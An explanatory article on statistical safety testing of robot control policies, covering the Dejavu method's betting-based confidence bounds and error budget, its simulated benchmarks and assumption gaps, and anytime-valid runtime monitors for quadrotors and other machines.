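The estimate could be too low by chance, so Dejavu uses an upper confidence bound. With an ordinary bound, the engineer has to fix the number of runs in advance, because checking after every batch and stopping at the first pass would give an unsafe policy many chances to pass by luck. Dejavu's bound is anytime-valid, meaning its stated confidence holds for every sample size at once.

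The calculation works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the candidate's average cost is below the limit. If the weighted costs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, each run changes the capital as follows:

new capital = old capital × [1 + λ(m − cost)]

Here m is the limit on the same scale, and λ is the stake, which the gambler chooses before seeing the run. If the average cost is m or more, the gambler cannot expect to make money. By Ville's inequality (1939), the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. For an error probability of 5 per cent, the capital must grow from 1 to 20.

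Suppose m is 0.3 and λ is 0.5. A run with a cost of 0.1 raises the capital by 10 per cent, so 32 such runs in a row would be enough to approve the candidate. A run with a cost of 0.9 lowers the capital by 30 per cent. The engineer can check after every run and stop as soon as the capital reaches 20.

The number of real runs needed depends on the margin between the candidate's average cost and the limit. When costs vary a lot between runs, halving the margin roughly quadruples that number. Training in a poor simulator tends to produce candidates with little or no margin. Testing them wastes real data but doesn't raise the error probability.

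### One error budget for all updates

Engineers may update a policy many times, and the risk of approving an unsafe candidate adds up over repeated tests. Tangri and Calliess therefore cap the total risk at 7.5 per cent across all future tests. The simplest way to divide this total gives the nth test a share of 1/(n(n+1)), so the first test gets a half, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth. These shares never add up to more than 1, however many tests there are.

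The shares soon become tiny, and a test with a smaller share needs more data. Dejavu therefore passes the share of each successful test on to later tests. If the approved policy is safe, the test made no error and its share is still available. If the policy is unsafe, the guarantee has already failed, and later errors can't make it fail again. After a long series of approvals, each test has a share of almost 5 per cent.

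When a candidate fails, Dejavu reuses the recorded runs to test the next candidate. This is valid only if nobody uses those runs, or the results of tests on them, to train or choose that candidate.

Tangri and Calliess allow another 2.5 per cent for the possibility that the first policy was unsafe. If the method's assumptions hold, the probability that any deployed policy's average cost ever exceeds the limit is then at most 10 per cent. The cost of an individual run can still exceed the limit.

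### Three benchmarks without a physical machine

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three simulated tasks. They trained candidates in one simulator, which they deliberately made too optimistic, and used a second simulator in place of the real system. The last column gives the amount of data Dejavu used from the second simulator, averaged over 20 repetitions.

| Task | What incurs a cost | Cost limit | How the "real" simulator differed | Steps of "real" data |
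|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner | Each step above 3.21 m/s | 5 | Motor gain 10–30% higher, mass and damping often lower | 9.57 million |
| Navigation | Each step in a hazard area or by a wall | 8 | Motor gain 10–30% higher, damping 10–35% lower, commands one step late | 8.65 million |
| Icy lake | Each visit to an icy tile | 1.4 | Moves succeeded 30–40% of the time instead of 50% | 0.80 million |

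Solo-8 receives 50 commands a second, so 9.57 million steps would take about 53 hours. That total covers checking the starting policy and testing up to 50 candidates. A fleet in service could collect this much data during its normal work, but it would be a lot for a single laboratory robot.

Dejavu met its safety guarantee on all three tasks and earned more reward than the other safe methods. High-confidence policy improvement, an older method that also tests candidates on recorded runs, was safe but hardly improved its policy. Constrained policy optimization, which learns directly on the target system, earned the most reward but often broke the cost limit. Twenty repetitions without a violation would only show that the failure rate is below about 14 per cent.

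SPiDR, which penalizes disagreement between simulators, was also safe and used no "real" data in the main comparison, though it earned less reward than Dejavu. However, Tangri and Calliess had chosen its penalty weight separately for each task by trying four or five values on the target system, and they did not count the data from those trials.

Their own results also violate the guarantee's assumption that the product of the weights never reaches its cap. Without a cap, the weights average 1, but with it they averaged 0.80 on the runner, 0.92 on the navigation task and 0.98 on the lake. The cap therefore took effect on all three tasks, which makes a candidate's cost look lower than it is.

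If the lost weight on the runner were unrelated to cost, a true average cost of 6.25 would be estimated as 5, which is exactly the limit. The worst-case error is much larger: if the weights lost 20 per cent at every step, the error formula would allow the estimate to be too low by 20. Dejavu still worked in these experiments, but the proof does not cover them.

### What the real data must still assume

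Dejavu requires the first policy to be safe, but it does not require the uncertainty set to contain the real system. Engineers can test the first policy on the real system, but they have to run it before they know it is safe. For the runner and the navigation task, Tangri and Calliess trained the first policy in simulation with a much stricter cost limit. They chose this limit by testing policies under the worst conditions in the target range. An engineer with a new robot may not know that range.

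Dejavu's guarantee also requires the real system to stay the same, because it treats the recorded runs as independent draws with the same dynamics and the same distribution of starting conditions. If a robot's joints wear, last month's runs may overstate how well a policy deployed today will perform. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that many systems run continuously without resets and change over time, but leave this problem to future work. They describe the amount of data needed as the method's main limitation.

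### What a guarantee attaches to

Tangri and Calliess criticize SPiDR because its guarantee "attaches to the training procedure, not to the individual trained policy". This is only partly fair, since the proof by As and colleagues does cover the trained policy's real cost, but only if the penalty is large enough. If one robot leaves the factory with a weak motor, the training procedure doesn't check whether the penalty is still large enough. Data recorded on that robot would include the motor's effect.

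As and colleagues want a policy to be safe the first time it runs on the real system, when nobody has data from that system. Dejavu can't help at that point because it has no baseline runs to reweight. A lunar lander on its first descent, for example, has no earlier landings to learn from. A first deployment therefore requires some assumption about the simulator's error, which real data can replace only later.

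The two methods could therefore work together, with SPiDR training a cautious first policy and Dejavu testing its replacements. Tangri and Calliess describe Dejavu as complementary to methods like SPiDR, and As et al. suggest combining simulation training with safe learning on the real system. Fitting the randomization to real data improves the training simulators but does not certify the resulting policy.

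An engineer who can safely run the new policy a few times could test it directly. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) combines a few physical runs with simulated ones to bound a policy's average performance. Its bounds are also valid at every sample size, though its examples are synthetic.

### A quadrotor that checked its own model

A runtime monitor checks a model's assumptions while the machine operates, and triggers a fallback if they appear to fail. An early example is *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017), which modelled a quadrotor's vertical flight with a simple equation and an unknown extra acceleration of up to 2 metres per second squared in either direction. The paper computed the heights and speeds from which a safe controller could avoid the floor and ceiling, however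 this acceleration varied within that range. A learning program flew the quadrotor inside this safe region, and the safe controller took over at its edge.

About 45 seconds into the flight, the researchers turned on a fan whose effect was strongest near the floor. Without the monitor, the quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly, even though the safe controller was designed for the worst disturbance in the assumed range. The monitor used each measured acceleration to update the probability that the real disturbance was within that range. When this probability fell below a threshold, the safe controller took over, and the quadrotor avoided the disturbed air for the rest of the flight.

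In another flight, the monitor compensated for a mistake caused by too little real data. The program had used the first 10 seconds of flight to estimate a new disturbance range, and the resulting safe region was too large. The monitor repeatedly stopped the quadrotor from approaching the ground until the program computed a better region from 20 seconds of data.

The monitor's guarantee bounded only the probability that the safe controller would maintain or improve the computed safety margin at the current moment, not the probability of staying safe for the whole flight. The fallback also came from the model that the monitor had flagged as unreliable. Climbing helped because the fan's effect weakened with height, but it might not have helped against a downdraught equally strong at every height.

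### Betting against the model

More recent monitors use the same kind of betting calculation as Dejavu, but the gambler bets that the model is wrong. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko et al., 2026) tests whether the real system lies inside an uncertainty set. Its monitor accepts only bets that would not make money on average under any model in the set. It raises an alarm when the gambler's capital reaches 1/α, so the probability of ever having a false alarm is at most α.

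In their example, a robot moves left or right along a line. In the model, it reaches the intended cell with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85, and otherwise slips the other way. In reality, a wind raises the probability to 0.95 for moves to the right and lowers it to 0.55 for moves to the left. One acceptable bet on a move to the right multiplies the capital by 1.1 if the move succeeds and by 0.4 if it fails. The average multiplier is 0.995 under the model in the set most favourable to the bet, but 1.065 in the real wind.

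With this bet, the capital reaches 20 after about 67 moves to the right. If the real success probability were 0.87, just outside the set, even the best possible bet would need about 1,800 moves.

A monitor that tracks only the overall success rate can also miss the wind entirely. If the robot moves left and right equally often, it reaches the intended cell 75 per cent of the time, exactly as the nominal model predicts. A monitor that estimates every cell separately could detect the wind, but might need the robot to visit each cell many times. Kurečka and colleagues' method combines evidence from situations that the designer chooses to treat as similar, such as moves in the same direction. In 925 tests across 23 environments, it detected errors sooner than existing monitors.

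Some simulators can generate outcomes but can't give their probabilities. *Betting against the simulator* (2026) handles these by comparing each real outcome with several simulated ones. If the simulator is correct, the real outcome is another draw from the same distribution. The simulator has to start from the system's current state and use the action actually taken. A simulator that ignored the action would be certain to cause a false alarm eventually. Using the actual action matters for adaptive policies, because their actions depend on what they have observed.

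Other monitors check a safety certificate instead of the whole model. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a barrier certificate, a score that must be at least 1 in unsafe states and never rise on average. If the score starts at 0.1, the certificate implies at least a 90 per cent chance of staying safe. The monitor accumulates evidence against the certificate when the score rises. In tests with a learned vision-language-action policy, combining the monitors with a planned intervention reduced unsafe runs and added only 0.43 milliseconds per step.

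*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) extends a proof about a simplified model to the Autoware driving software by monitoring whether the running software stays within the model's constraints. The experiments used simulated vehicles, so they did not test whether the proof carries over to real roads.

### What a monitor misses and how late it acts

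A monitor can check only assumptions stated in a measurable form. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on computer-controlled physical systems. They found that researchers rarely state assumptions precisely enough to test, and often leave those about sensing and perception vague. Sensor faults caused many of the small racing car's crashes, and a monitor that checked only its speed and steering would have missed those faults. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a monitor needs access to the relevant physical state to detect a violated assumption.

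The monitor can also fail. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists out-of-date information, wrong thresholds and too many alerts among the causes. It recommends specifying a response and a deadline for every condition the monitor checks, because an alarm is useless if it comes too late to make the machine safe.

Statistical evidence can take too long to build up. The racing car took ten lidar scans a second, so 67 observations would have taken almost all of its seven-second run. Lowering the alarm threshold would give an earlier warning but cause more false alarms. Fisac and colleagues faced the same tradeoff, because a stricter threshold made the safe controller interrupt the flight for minor deviations.

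A sudden failure may not trigger a statistical alarm. Suppose the barrier score in Cao and colleagues' method jumps from 0.1 to 1 in a single step. Even with the largest stake the method allows, the evidence grows only from 1 to 10, below the alarm threshold of 20 for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. The machine would already be in an unsafe state without an alarm. Cao and colleagues say that their monitor detects evidence against the certificate and does not predict when the machine will become unsafe.

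Faster checks help only if the machine still has time to respond. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that periodic checks cannot protect an assumption that may fail at any moment before an irreversible action. Preventing harm also requires a limit on how much conditions can change between checks. The paper also recommends treating missing or outdated evidence as unknown rather than as a sign that all is well.

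A fallback also has to work under the conditions that triggered it. *RAYA* (2026) describes a learned method for deciding when and how to intervene. Its developers tested it on a small Crazyflie quadrotor in the airflow from two fans. In one set of flights they attached a 3-gram object, and in the other they cut the command to one motor by 40 per cent. The controller had no model of either change. It completed all five flights in each set, while three other controllers completed none.

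Five flights are too few to establish a low failure rate. In one of the flights with the weakened motor, the quadrotor touched the floor before recovering and finishing the course. The researchers counted that flight as a success, but it would have broken a guarantee that the quadrotor never touches the floor.
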